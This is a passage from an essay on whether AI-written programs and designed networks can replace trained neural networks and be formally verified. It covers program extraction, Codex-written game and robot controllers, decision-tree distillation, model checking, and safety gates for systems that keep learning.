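The comparison between cats and people is weak evidence for this. People got much better at physics over the past few centuries without getting any better at writing down how they see. Song and colleagues make a similar point in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* with the example of a physicist who can program a rocket but can't write a program that recognizes her mother. The share of its knowledge that a model can write down could also fall even as the amount rises. If a new model knows three times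 as much as the old one but can write down only twice as much, the share drops by a third.

Song and colleagues describe the limit as a form of capability reduction, which they discuss as a way to make systems safer. A rocket's steering program, for example, does not need to recognise faces. The limit becomes a problem when the job depends on a skill that nobody can write down.

### Reading a program out of a network

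MIPS is the most complete attempt to extract programs from weights. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao, Tegmark and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a modest first step. It works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a few numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. MIPS runs automatically in four stages.

1. **Train.** MIPS looks for the smallest network that does the task with 100% accuracy on test examples.
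2. **Simplify.** Many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour. MIPS converts the weights to a standard form and rounds any that are within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. **Find the states.** It records the hidden state at every step. If the states fall into tight clusters, it labels each cluster with bits or whole numbers, which turns the network into a lookup table.
4. **Find the formulas.** It searches for a simple formula that reproduces the table, and writes the result in Python.

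For the addition of two binary numbers, the hidden states fell into four clusters, which is what two bits would produce. The core of the extracted program is

```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b + c + d > 1
```

Here c and d are the next digits of the two numbers, starting from the right. The symbol `^` gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. To add 3 (binary 11) and 1 (binary 01), the program starts with b = 0 and the digits 1 and 1, so it outputs 0 and sets b to 1. With the digits 1 and 0, it outputs 0 and keeps b at 1. With no digits left, it outputs 1, and the answer is 100, which is 4. So b is the carry taught in school arithmetic. The network had learned to carry from examples alone, and Michaud and colleagues then proved that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly.

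MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks of this sort. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30, given example inputs and outputs and three tries at writing a program. Together they solved 43, including 13 that only MIPS solved and 11 that only GPT-4 Turbo solved. Michaud and colleagues had dropped every task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so MIPS's score measures only how often it can extract a program from a network that has fully learned its task.

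MIPS failed on some tasks that a programmer can code in one line, such as finding the largest number so far and telling whether a number is even. Sometimes noise in the hidden states put a few wrong entries in the lookup table, so no simple formula fitted it. Sometimes the network had stored a quantity as a continuous value, so there were no clusters to label. These networks were tiny, with at most 81 numbers in the hidden state.

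Extracted code can also be correct but hard to follow. Without the simplifying stage, the program that adds up the last five numbers contained constants such as 198, 480 and −187. With it, the program stored the five numbers in five variables and added them.

Michaud and colleagues listed transformers, the type of network behind language models, among the next things to try, and two papers from early 2026 extend the work to them. *Weights to Code* extracts readable programs from a variant called the Discrete Transformer. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* translates transformers into RASP, a programming language designed to describe the operations they can perform. The harder step would be to extract a previously unknown algorithm from a network large enough to be worth replacing.

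### Breakout, from 99 points to 864

Language models that write the program directly have progressed much faster. Jiayi Weng maintains EnvPool, software that runs games and simulated robots for AI research, and wanted to test it with automatic players that needed little computing power. *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng's account from May 2026, describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote such players as ordinary programs. Codex ran each program, studied the logs and videos, edited the code and tried again, without training a network.

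In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The score rose in steps, each with an identifiable cause.

- An early version tried to predict where the ball would land, and scored 99.
- A better version reached 387. It could return the ball indefinitely, but the ball had settled into a loop that hit no more bricks.
- Codex made the program aim off-centre after a long stretch without points, which broke the loop and brought the score to 507.
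- The paddle had been running too far ahead of fast, low balls. Fixing this gave 839.
- Late in the game, the off-centre aim was pulling the paddle away from the last bricks. The program now drops it as the ball gets close, and scores 864, the maximum.

These versions read the ball's position from the console's 128 bytes of memory. Codex later replaced that part with code that finds the ball, paddle and bricks by their colours on the screen, and the program reached 864 again.

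Weng then had Codex work through 57 Atari games unattended. It made three attempts at each game using the screen and three using the game's memory, 342 in all, and was not allowed to read the games' source code. Weng compared the programs with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that trains a network by trial and error to favor actions that lead to more points. On a scale where 1 is a human player's level, the programs that used the screen had a median score of 0.32 after about a million steps of play, well ahead of PPO. After nearly ten million steps, their median was 0.81, while two versions of PPO had about 0.88 and 0.92 at ten million.

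The programs improved faster than PPO at first but ended slightly behind it. PPO was far stronger in some games, including Atlantis, Video Pinball and Road Runner. PPO is also not a very strong baseline, since other networks trained for much longer score many times the human level on the median Atari game. The comparison counts only steps of play, not the computing that Codex used to read logs and write code.

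The programs failed in a more basic way at Montezuma's Revenge, a game with long routes and rare rewards. One attempt scored 400 points by playing a fixed sequence of 86 moves without reacting to what happened in the game. Weng thinks such games need programs with search and long-term memory.

### A program that beat its author

*AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) tested how a program compares with the model that wrote it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, wrote a complete Python program to play each of 16 one-player text games, such as Blackjack, 2048 and the sliding-tile fifteen puzzle. A program scored 0 if it made an illegal move, and otherwise between 0.5 and 1 depending on how well it played. The model revised the more promising versions, for 89 rounds on average.

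The finished programs earned an average reward of 0.870. Gemini 2.5 Flash itself earned 0.673 when it chose the moves directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, earned 0.707, and GPT-5.2 with reasoning set to high earned 0.844.

The lead over GPT-5.2 isn't very meaningful, because the programs did better in three games, worse in five and equally well in eight, and GPT-5.2 played each game only five times. The lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash is more interesting because it suggests that a model can write a program that plays better than the model itself, by testing the program and correcting its mistakes. That partly answers the worry that only human-level AI could do this, since Gemini 2.5 Flash was never close to human level in general. The programs also cost almost nothing to run, while the GPT-5.2 games cost about $640, as we would expect from the argument about learning and running.

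Lou and colleagues left two-player games out of this test. A good player has to anticipate an opponent, which usually means searching through possible moves during the game. To search, the program would need its own model of how the game works, which they considered much harder to write.

### Walking robots and what the models knew

Controlling a robot is a harder test than playing Breakout because joints move continuously and small errors build up. Weng's Codex also wrote a controller for Ant, a four-legged robot with eight joints in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Its first version used a rhythmic gait and scored about 2,290, which tuning raised to about 3,160. Codex then added planning. Before each movement, the program tries dozens of small variations on the gait in its own copy of the simulator and picks the best. This raised the score above 6,000, within the usual range for trained networks.

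Nearly half of that score comes from having access to a simulator while the program runs. That simulator is perfectly accurate because the robot is itself simulated. A program on a real robot would have only an approximate model of its body and the floor.

Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, gave the language model less information. Their method, PromptPO, gives Gemini 3 Pro the code that defines the program's observations, actions and rewards, but not the code for how the world responds. Gemini writes ten programs per round and receives the best one, with its results, before the next round. PromptPO matched or beat the best reinforcement learning method in 15 of 19 tasks, and in 11 it needed less than a tenth as much practice.

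All four losses, including Ant, were in MuJoCo. PromptPO did much better with a robot arm, for which the program chooses where the hand should move instead of how hard to turn each joint. So the difficulty seems to be in handling forces, not in controlling machines generally. In a simulation of a diabetic patient, a task fairly close to the drip pump's, PromptPO wrote simple rules that set the insulin dose every five minutes for 20 days. These rules did better than a network trained with PPO.

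The model may have seen some of these tasks in its training data. For one standard maze, it reproduced the layout from the published documentation, so Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill drew a new one. They also generated five random grid worlds that no model could have seen. PromptPO matched the trained networks on all five, including two that neither method solved.

In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), Zhang, Cui and colleagues gave Codex, now running on GPT-6 Astra, the complete source code of each environment, so Codex could work out exactly how every action changed the environment and which actions earned points. The finished programs still had to act on the same observations as the networks.

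The programs beat networks trained by ordinary reinforcement learning in 15 of 16 tasks, which included StarCraft battles, grid mazes and a moon lander. The exception was a battle of eight marines against nine, which the programs won 85% of the time and the networks 95%. Networks that also learn a model of their environment beat the programs in four tasks, two of which involved a two-legged walker. The programs needed far less practice. In a maze with a locked door, Codex reached the target score in 1,789 steps, while the best network needed 400,000.

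Most of this advantage must have come from what GPT-6 Astra already knew and from its practice runs, rather than from the source code. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the tasks without the source code, the programs still beat the ordinary networks in the same 15 of 16. Having the code raised the score in eight tasks, lowered it in three and made no difference in five.

Some of the networks had also received little training. In one battle, the standard method won no games after two million training steps, but it might have won some with longer training. The results show that programs need less experience, but not that they would still be ahead if experience were unlimited.

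In further tasks, both sides had only recordings of earlier attempts and could not practise. The table gives average scores on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert level.

| Task | Programs | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a ball through a maze | 177 | 62 |
| Walking a four-legged robot through a maze | 72 | 63 |
| Doing chores with a robot arm in a kitchen | 90 | 54 |
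| Making simulated robots run and hop | 60 | 81 |
| Using a robot hand with many joints | 17 | 35 |

The programs won where the main difficulty was deciding what to do next, and lost where it was fine movement. Access to the source code mattered much more here. In a kitchen task with few successful recordings, programs written with the source code finished all four chores 92% of the time, compared with 3% for programs written without it.

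Not all of these controllers were explicit programs in the usual sense. For one running robot, Codex fitted a statistical formula to 10,000 recorded movements, and the controller relies on the fitted numbers. It resembles a small trained network in that nobody wrote its behaviour as instructions.

The programs could also be brittle. Four of them navigated grid mazes perfectly when they could see an area of seven squares by seven. With a view of five by five, none succeeded more than 1% of the time, partly because they expected the data in a different format. After Codex revised them once, without further practice, all four succeeded at least 98% of the time. But when Codex revised the program that commanded eight marines so that it could command 27 against 30, the revised program won no battles.

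### Photographs

A position or a joint angle is a number with a clear meaning, whereas a photograph contains millions of numbers that mean little individually. In 2024, supporters of constructability, the version without proofs, tried to build a readable recogniser for one category of flower, mostly daisies. They planned to cut a picture into parts, recognise each part separately and combine the parts by a written rule, such as that petals around a disc make a flower head.

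Half of the test pictures showed the flower, so guessing would have scored 50%. The readable recogniser scored 76% according to the project's write-up, or 79% according to a figure quoted in the discussion below it. An ordinary deep network scored 92%, so the recogniser made between two and a half and three times as many mistakes. The two accounts also differ on whether each part's detector was limited to 1,000 parameters or 1,000 neurons. A network with 1,000 neurons can have many more than 1,000 parameters, so this affects how fair the comparison is.

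Even this recogniser relied on trained networks. Small ones detected petals and discs, and a large one cut the pictures into parts. The project's members had hoped that AI models would sort the parts into categories, but the models were too unreliable, so the members did it by hand. The recogniser was a quick prototype using 2024 models, so it is weak evidence about what is possible in the long run.

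Codex has since written programs with a limited ability to see. One plays a first-person shooter by using colour thresholds to find enemies, supplies and doorways on the screen, and it also reads a few public game variables such as health and ammunition. The thresholds work because the game's designers drew them in consistent colours. Weng is otherwise enthusiastic about such programs, but can't imagine an agent solving ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, in pure Python without a neural network.

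### Stockfish and the Bitter Lesson

Supporters of constructability point to Stockfish, a chess program that was already far stronger than any human player before it used deep learning. Its Elo rating rose from 2,748 to 3,528 over about a decade, while its code stayed at around 14,000 lines. By the usual formula, a player rated 780 points higher should score about 99% against the weaker one. People made these improvements through small, automatically tested edits, and under constructability, AI would build other systems the same way.

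Stockfish shows how far readable code can go, but chess suits programs unusually well. The rules are exact and the computer can look at millions of positions a second, so a rough judgement of each position is enough for excellent play. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a neural network to judge positions, which made it stronger. In Go, where positions are much harder to judge, nobody has written a top-level program without a network.

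The usual objection to hand-built intelligence comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton. Sutton argues that researchers have repeatedly built their own knowledge of a subject into AI systems, and that search and learning, general methods that use more computation, have repeatedly overtaken those systems. This happened in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. On this view, a program of explicit rules for recognising daisies will eventually do worse than a bigger network trained on more data.

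The supporters of constructability reply that the lesson is about using computation at scale, not deep learning specifically, and that an AI that writes, tests and rewrites code also turns computation into ability. Weng argues that the rule-based systems of earlier decades failed partly because they took people too much work to maintain. Each new rule fixed one case and broke another, until people were afraid to delete anything. A coding agent can rerun every old test after each change and keep simplifying the code.

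This reply answers the part of the objection about human effort, and the Atari and StarCraft programs support it. But Sutton also argued that the contents of minds are too complicated to describe in simple terms, and the reply doesn't address that. If recognising a face depends on a million small regularities, a program has to include them in some form, whoever writes it. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill add that language models learned from human writing, so their programs may not get far beyond what people know how to do.

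### Which jobs could a program take over?

In control tasks and games where a short list of meaningful numbers captures the important facts, replacing a network with a program is already realistic. An engineer designing an insulin pump or a traffic controller should probably try an AI-written program before training a network. Networks are still better at running and dexterous manipulation, although results on the Ant task suggest that planning with a good simulator can narrow that gap.

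**Perception.** There is no comparable evidence for natural images or speech. A program can process a camera's output when someone controls the scene, as in a game or perhaps on a factory line with fixed lighting. Elsewhere, a trained network will have to turn the picture into facts that a program can use.

**Language.** Programs can follow instructions if the language is small enough. In BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks with commands such as "go to the red ball", the programs by Zhang and colleagues succeeded every time without seeing any demonstrations, while the best trained network averaged 65%. But BabyAI's commands use a tiny artificial subset of English. When choosing games, Lou and colleagues excluded nine that involve free conversation, such as Mafia, in which players try to work out who is lying.

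Two rough estimates of how long a program for real conversation would be differ by a factor of 250. Supporters of constructability suggest that someone who learns one new concept a minute for 20 years ends up with about 10 million concepts. At ten lines each, that makes 100 million lines of code, about as many as macOS has. The other estimate starts from the network. If a language model has a trillion weights, each holding one bit of information it needs, and a line of code carries about 40 bits, the program would need 25 billion lines. A large part of that might be a plain database of facts, which is easy to write down, but nobody knows how large a part. Nobody has written even a small program that converses well.

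Every program described here does one job, with a score fixed in advance. A trained network did the rest of the work in each case. For Breakout, Codex decided which experiments to run, noticed in a video that the ball was moving in a loop, and thought of aiming off-centre. No explicit program can do this kind of open-ended research across many different problems. A laboratory that deployed only programs would still need its network to write new programs and revise old ones when conditions changed.

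## Does verifiability come from the program format or from design?

Anyone can turn a trained network into source code. A short script could print each ReLU as a line such as

`h17 = max(0, 0.318*x1 - 1.204*x2 + 0.077*x3 - 0.551)`

and finish with a few lines that add up the results. An ACAS Xu network would come to about 300 lines with no loops, which is shorter than the parser that Claude verified. But each `max` still has two cases, so there are still up to 2^300 combinations to check. Printing the weights as code proves nothing new about them.

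The two-ReLU network for the motor controller was easy to verify because whoever chose its weights knew where the cases divide. This suggests that verifiability depends less on the format than on how somebody arrived at the contents.

### Search and design

Alex Flint develops this idea in *Search versus design*. Search means trying many candidates and keeping the ones that score best on an objective, as gradient descent and natural selection do. In design, engineers build something from parts whose behaviour they can describe. Flint uses the term "abstraction layer" for a part together with a simple, accurate description of it. A database is one, because a programmer can store and retrieve a row without knowing where the bits go. An artifact is comprehensible if it has such a description, its parts are comprehensible in turn, and joining them takes only limited work at each level.

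Unlike a car, a network that tells cats from dogs doesn't meet this definition. Its overall function is simple to describe (it takes a picture and returns a label), but nobody can describe its parts that simply.

Flint's main example is a person who must sort lists of whole numbers without ever making a mistake. Training a network for this is easy because examples can be generated without limit. But any set of tests has a longest list and a largest number, and passing them doesn't prove that the network can sort longer lists or larger numbers. A hand-written sorting program might insert one item at a time into its proper place, so that after k steps the first k items are in order. This description explains the program to a reader and gives the loop invariant needed to prove that it works for lists of every length.

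Flint writes about the trust people gain from understanding something, not about machine-checked proofs, but the two often need the same descriptions. Flint also points out that most valid Python programs are tangled, so a search through them would normally find a tangled one. If Flint is also right about proofs, a designed network should be easy to verify and a program found by search should be hard to verify, and researchers have now tried both.

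### Networks that a language model wrote

Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied neural networks built without training. For each one, Claude read a plain-language description of a task and wrote a short Python program that set every weight. The researchers proved 12 of the 15 networks exact on every input in a stated range, each in about a minute of processor time or less. One of the 12, which computes the day of the week, first needed a repair because Claude had written 4 instead of 5 for one constant, so every result was off by a day. Of the other three networks, one computes income tax to within $1.90, and two do tasks with noisy data that have no exact answer.

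The researchers then generated 30 new tasks at random and gave each to a fresh Claude session. They proved that 25 of the first attempts were exact. The other five were tax schedules, which were off by at most 11 cents at any whole-dollar amount in a test run.

Among the original 15 is one that checks card numbers. The rule is to double every second digit, add together the digits of any two-digit result, and see whether the grand total is a multiple of 10. There are 10^16 possible 16-digit numbers, but every hidden unit in Claude's network uses the same grand total and compares it with a different threshold. Each digit contributes between 0 and 9, so the total lies between 0 and 144, and the proof has only 145 cases to cover. The proof took a tenth of a second, although the network has 31,298 weights, more than twice as many as an ACAS Xu network.

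Gradient descent never produced this solution. After training on ten million examples, networks of the same shape were right about half the time, no better than chance.

A proof like this must also hold in float32 arithmetic, and the 2^24 condition ensures that it does. If the terms of a sum are multiples of one unit and their absolute values total at most 2^24 units, float32 can represent every partial sum exactly, so no rounding occurs. In the card network the largest such total is 44,405, far below 2^24 (16,777,216). Under this condition, running a network on every possible input counts as a proof, because any other machine with standard float32 arithmetic must get the same results.

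Another network finds shortest distances on a map whose roads have lengths from 1 to 5. It gives the starting place the number 4,096 and every other place 0. In each round, it replaces each place's number with the largest of that number and each neighbour's number minus the length of the road between them. After enough rounds, a place at distance d has the number 4,096 − d, from which the network recovers d. The researchers checked this update on all of the roughly 17 million possible pairs of input numbers, and induction on the number of rounds extends the result to maps of any size.

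The proof also shows where the network fails. Its numbers can't fall below 0, so it reports every distance above 4,096 as 4,096. The network had passed every test on maps with up to 200 places, but those tests could not have found the fault because no distance on such a map can exceed 199 × 5 = 995. Bhattacharjee and colleagues correctly predicted that on a chain of roads of length 5, the first error would come at the 820th road, since 820 × 5 = 4,100. The limit came from Claude's choice of 4,096 as the starting number, not from rounding, since the float32 condition would have allowed a starting number of over 8 million.

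They also changed single weights at random to compare how well tests and proofs detected the resulting errors. Tests on 20,000 random inputs missed 42 of the 567 changes that made a network inexact, whereas the proofs determined in every case whether the network was still exact.

So a network can be very easy to verify. Simple weights help, but they can't be the whole reason, since verifying ReLU networks is hard in general even if every weight is −1, 0 or 1. The proofs were short because somebody understood each network's structure and the researchers chose a proof method to fit it, counting totals for the card network and using induction for the map. This doesn't make networks a good format for such tasks, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues concede that an ordinary program is simpler for a stand-alone rule. They also didn't verify any transformers, or any task like conversation, which has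 no exact answer to compare with.

### When the world is small

A proof about a network that controls something has to cover the consequences of a series of decisions. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Dennis Gross (2026) had two language models write the weights of small policy networks, which pick an action in each situation. A tool called a model checker then calculated the probability that each network meets a requirement, instead of estimating it from trial runs. There were three environments, including one in which a taxi with a small fuel tank has to carry two passengers across a grid of 25 squares. All 18 networks achieved the best possible probability on the first attempt.

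Gross then added the requirement that the taxi never carry a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel before both jobs are done. One network met it with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of all possible states. The language model edited the weights to raise that share and reached 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. After one round of feedback from the model checker, the probability returned to 1. Judging the networks by their share of optimal actions would have favored the one that failed the requirement.

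However, this kind of proof doesn't depend on anyone having designed the network. The model checker queries the policy for its action in the starting state, works out which states could follow, and repeats this for each new state until no more appear. It doesn't use the weights. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the method to policies in which a language model chooses every action. A prompt describes the current state, and a small piece of code reads the action out of the reply. The method works despite the model's billions of unexplained weights because the model only receives prompts from a finite list.

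These proofs are possible because the environments have few states, at most 16,496 in the ones Gross used. The approach fails when there are too many states to list, as there are once users can type whatever they like.

### Assembly code found by random search

In *CryptOpt*, Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues tried the opposite combination, a program found by search. Secure web connections rely on multiplying and squaring numbers modulo a large prime, and programmers have often written this code by hand in assembly language because compilers produce slow code for it. CryptOpt starts from a correct version. It swaps one instruction for another or changes the order of two operations, times the result on a real processor, and keeps the change if the code is no slower. After many rounds, the code runs on average 1.74 times as fast as code compiled by GCC. A particular instruction may be where it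 is only because the code ran no slower that way.

CryptOpt finds its assembly code by search, and the code comes with a proof. This is a counterexample to Flint's argument that for the products of search we "have no way to establish trust" other than black-box testing. A checker, proven correct in Coq, compares the assembly with a reference program that already has a proof. It works through both programs with symbols in place of numbers and records a formula for what each register holds. If one program computes (x + y) + z and the other computes z + (y + x), the checker sorts the terms and finds that the formulas are the same. If the formulas for the final results match, the two programs give the same output for every input.

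The code has no branches that depend on the data, so having only one path to follow makes the comparison much easier. But the reference program matters most. Kuepper and colleagues also ran the same search on C code from libsecp256k1, a library that Bitcoin uses. The result was 4% faster than the library's hand-optimised assembly. They had the same checker as before, but they could not verify the result because they had no reference program that matched the library's version.

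The agents that wrote the record-breaking FizzBuzz program also benefited from a precise definition of the right output. In both cases, nobody needed to understand the fast program as long as somebody had carefully designed the reference it had to match. An AI system whose job has no such reference can't be verified this way.

### Decision trees copied from networks

A decision tree selects an action through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a pole leans more than two degrees to the left. It is an explicit program made of nested `if` statements, but a training procedure chooses the questions and thresholds.

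*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to copy a neural network. Each tree plays the game, the network supplies the action it would have taken in each situation, and the next tree is trained on all the network's actions collected so far. VIPER gives more weight to situations in which a wrong move would do the most harm. For the Atari game Pong, this weighting cut the tree needed for a perfect score from 7,967 nodes to 769.

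They proved three main kinds of result.

- For Pong, they calculated how far each of five game states could change without changing the tree's action. This took just under 3 seconds per state.
- For a simplified Pong played against a wall, they proved that a tree of about 31 nodes never loses. The proof took under 5 seconds.
- For cart-pole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, they proved that the pole stays up for the first ten steps, using simplified equations of motion. A tree with 3 nodes is enough for a perfect score in this task.

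The first attempt at the simplified Pong proof failed and produced a counterexample, which showed that the paddle could swing back and forth and miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. Making the paddle slightly longer fixed the problem, but Bastani and colleagues also found the part of the tree responsible and fixed it by adding one question at the top. The second fix shows an advantage of a readable format, since a network has no obvious place to insert such a rule. However, the tree had picked up the fault in copying the network, which hadn't lost in that situation.

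The network verifier Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the five Pong states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. Reluplex dates from 2017, and current verifiers are far faster, so the gap has probably narrowed. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) reports times only for networks, because trees need different software, so it doesn't provide a newer comparison.

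### How size affects the proof

The time to verify a single decision grows roughly in proportion to the size of the tree. The 7,967-node Pong tree took 36 to 40 seconds per state, about ten times as long as the smaller one. Verifying a long series of decisions is much harder.

Suppose the cart and pole can start anywhere in a small box of positions and speeds. The tree's thresholds cut the box into pieces and assign each piece one action. Each piece then moves according to the laws of motion, and the thresholds cut it again. If every piece split in two at every step, there would be 2^200 pieces after 200 steps. The number of cases can therefore explode over time steps, much as it does over the layers of a neural network, where it makes verification hard. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) calls this growth the dominant bottleneck for proofs about controllers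 in operation.

König, Marton and colleagues (2026) showed in *VESPA* that a tree can pass a ten-step proof and still fail in a longer run. They trained 21 new cart-pole trees by VIPER's method and tried to verify each for 200 steps. None passed, and for 20 of them the researchers found actual runs in which the pole fell or the cart left its track. One tree had a nearly perfect average score and passed a ten-step proof, which covers about a fifth of a second in the standard simulation. It still failed, though from only 12 of 100 million random starting positions.

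They then used the failures to improve trees trained by a different method. Their verifier traces a failure back to the earlier states that led to it, and training restarts from those states. On cart-pole, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 64 to at least 93, but no tree reached 200, and in 40 of 48 runs the verifier ran out of memory. They did much better on a task in which a car has to rock its way out of a valley, where the state consists of two numbers instead of cart-pole's four. In 53 of 60 runs, they ended with a tree proven to reach the goal within 200 steps from every starting position.

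These trees are small, with at most 128 possible endings. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, needed about 1,800 questions per tree to copy the networks that steer five simulated drones around a grid. The trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time. Trees with 4,200 questions matched the networks 98.3% of the time but took 71% longer to verify. In a model checker, the 1,800-question trees met 16 of 18 requirements. The calculated chance of a collision was 0.3%, but this figure relies partly on estimates of how the other drones behave, so it isn't a guaranteed upper limit.

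The result also doesn't carry over to the networks. Tree and network disagree on 2.1% of decisions, and a flight lasts up to 200 steps. A worst-case bound has to assume that every disagreement causes a collision, which adds 200 × 0.021 = 4.2 to the collision probability, so the bound is useless because no probability can exceed 1. In simulation the networks collided slightly less often than the trees, at a rate of 0.2%, but an operator who wants to rely on the analysis has to fly the trees. The trees captured every target 43.8% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the networks, a loss that might be worth accepting.

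A person also can't take in a tree of that size. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that one can always list the rules behind a single decision of a VIPER tree, but that people can't work through a deep tree themselves. Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors look only at the branches near collisions, which have 8 to 15 questions each.

### Policy programs written by AI

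Trees come from a training procedure, whereas coding agents such as Codex write controllers much as a programmer would. Those controllers play Breakout, steer walking robots and dose insulin, but the accounts of them give scores and no proofs. AI-written programs have been verified for a related job, deciding whether an action is allowed. In *VeriGuard* (2025), a language model turns a user's safety requirements into code, tests the code and has it formally verified against stated conditions. The code then intercepts each action that an AI agent attempts. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) uses a language model to translate written instructions into verified rules in Cedar, a language for access policies. A separate engine enforces the rules.

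Proving that a controller does its job well requires a model of its environment. Bastani and colleagues had no such model for Atari Pong, so they used a simplified version of the game. For some of the tasks Codex has solved, the environment's complete source code is available. Codex's grid-maze programs would be a sensible first target, because a maze has few enough states for a model checker to handle. The program for the four-legged Ant robot would be much harder to verify, because it runs a physics simulator to choose each movement.

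Codex improves its programs by patching them, which could make them harder to follow. In Breakout, it added the rule about aiming off-centre and later an exception to that rule. Two such conditions are easy to understand, but twenty independent ones have about a million combinations. Flint compares software that grows this way to a house where people keep adding electrical cables without removing the old ones. Design avoids this by alternating between adding things and reorganising them into parts with simple descriptions.

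Jiayi Weng, who ran the Breakout experiment, expects coding agents to keep simplifying their code. They can, but the score depends only on what the program does, so an agent has little reason to simplify it unless someone asks. A rising score also doesn't show whether the code is getting clearer or more tangled, so someone would have to track that separately over many revisions.

When people such as the seL4 team wrote proofs themselves, they had a reason to write clear code, because tangled code took them longer to prove correct. An AI that can write hundreds of thousands of lines of proof about a small parser has much less need to simplify the parser. As proofs become easier to produce, a larger share of verified programs may therefore be tangled.

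A recipient could ask for clarity directly. In Dafny, each method (a named block of code that other code can call) can have its own specification, and proofs about code that calls the method use only that specification. This is close to Flint's abstraction layer. The checker confirms that each method meets its specification, and the recipient can insist that both be short. A person would still have to judge whether the specifications are simple enough to be useful.

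### Programs that call networks

Many systems will combine both formats. The simplest arrangement puts a program after the network:

`u = min(max(network(image), -1), 1)`

The motor controller's proof still applies because it covers only the guard and treats the guard's input as an arbitrary number. It would still hold if a random number generator replaced the network, although the arm would then move erratically within its limits.

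The same applies to the rules that Mondl and colleagues generate. If a rule lets a customer-service agent refund up to £100 without approval, the engine will block an unapproved refund of £101, but the agent could still pay £99 to any number of fraudsters unless another rule limits the total. König and colleagues make a related point about shields, components that override a learned policy's unsafe actions. Instead of proving the policy safe, designers must prove the shield safe and keep it in place for as long as the system runs.

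A guard can still make it possible to prove something valuable. A vehicle driving towards a wall at 10 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. A guard could pass on the network's commands while the vehicle has more room than it needs to stop, and brake otherwise. If the guard reacts fast enough and the brakes work, the vehicle never hits the wall, whatever the network commands.

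This proof assumes that the guard receives the correct distance to the wall. If a second network estimates the distance from camera images, the proof needs an assumption about how wrong the estimate can be. Without one, the estimate might be 50 metres when the wall is 2 metres away, and only a vehicle that never moves is provably safe. An engineer could assume that the estimate is never more than 1 metre too high, and have the guard brake when the estimate is 11 metres. The theorem then holds only where that assumption does, and evidence for the assumption has to come from tests or from a network verifier.

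Nobody has a program that can replace a trained network for reading camera images. A vehicle like this one would therefore need a network for that job, and the proof has to assume that the network is right.

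## Can a successor that keeps learning or builds further systems be verified?

CompCert compiles every file by the same steps, so a proof finished before release still holds years later. A successor that keeps learning will behave differently next year, and a proof written today can't establish how, because that depends on data nobody has seen yet.

A proof can still cover the learning procedure. For example, it can show that the procedure always finishes, or that every update preserves a particular condition, called an invariant, whatever the data.

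### A learner behind a gate

Suppose the controller of a robot arm reads the position error e and the arm's speed v, and sends the motor the command

`u = a*e + b*v`

A learning routine adjusts a and b after each day's work. The engineer wants a guarantee that the controller never amplifies sensor noise, meaning that if noise shifts each reading by at most δ, the command shifts by at most δ. The largest possible shift is (|a| + |b|)δ, so the guarantee holds exactly when |a| + |b| ≤ 1. A few lines of code, called the gate, compute this sum for every proposed update and keep the old values if the sum exceeds 1.

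| Day | a | b | Sum of absolute values | Gate's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.7 | |
| Monday | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.9 | Accept |
| Tuesday | 0.9 | −0.3 | 1.2 | Refuse |
| Wednesday | −0.7 | −0.2 | 0.9 | Accept |

The proof is by induction. The starting values meet the condition, the gate accepts only values that meet it, and a refused update leaves the values unchanged. The condition therefore holds after any number of updates on any data. The proof assumes nothing about the learning routine except that it can change a and b only through the gate, so the routine could be a trained network or the work of an adversary.

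Wednesday's update changes *a* to a negative number, so the motor pushes the arm away from its target, but the guarantee still holds. The gate rejected Tuesday's update, which might have been an improvement.

This gate takes little compute because the property reduces to a formula in two numbers. For a large network, the gate would have to run a network verifier after every update and reject any update the verifier couldn't finish checking in time.

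*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) applies the idea to a system that runs AI agents. The system gains capabilities in six stages, each gated by an acceptance suite fixed in advance, while a core set of safety invariants stays the same. A machine-checked proof shows that nothing bypasses the gate, but it covers only a model of the system.

A proof about a learning procedure can also limit how much worse it does on new data than on old, if both come from the same source. Suppose a learner chooses among N possible settings using n examples. By a standard result, with 95% probability its error rates on old and new data differ by at most

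√(ln(40N) / 2n).

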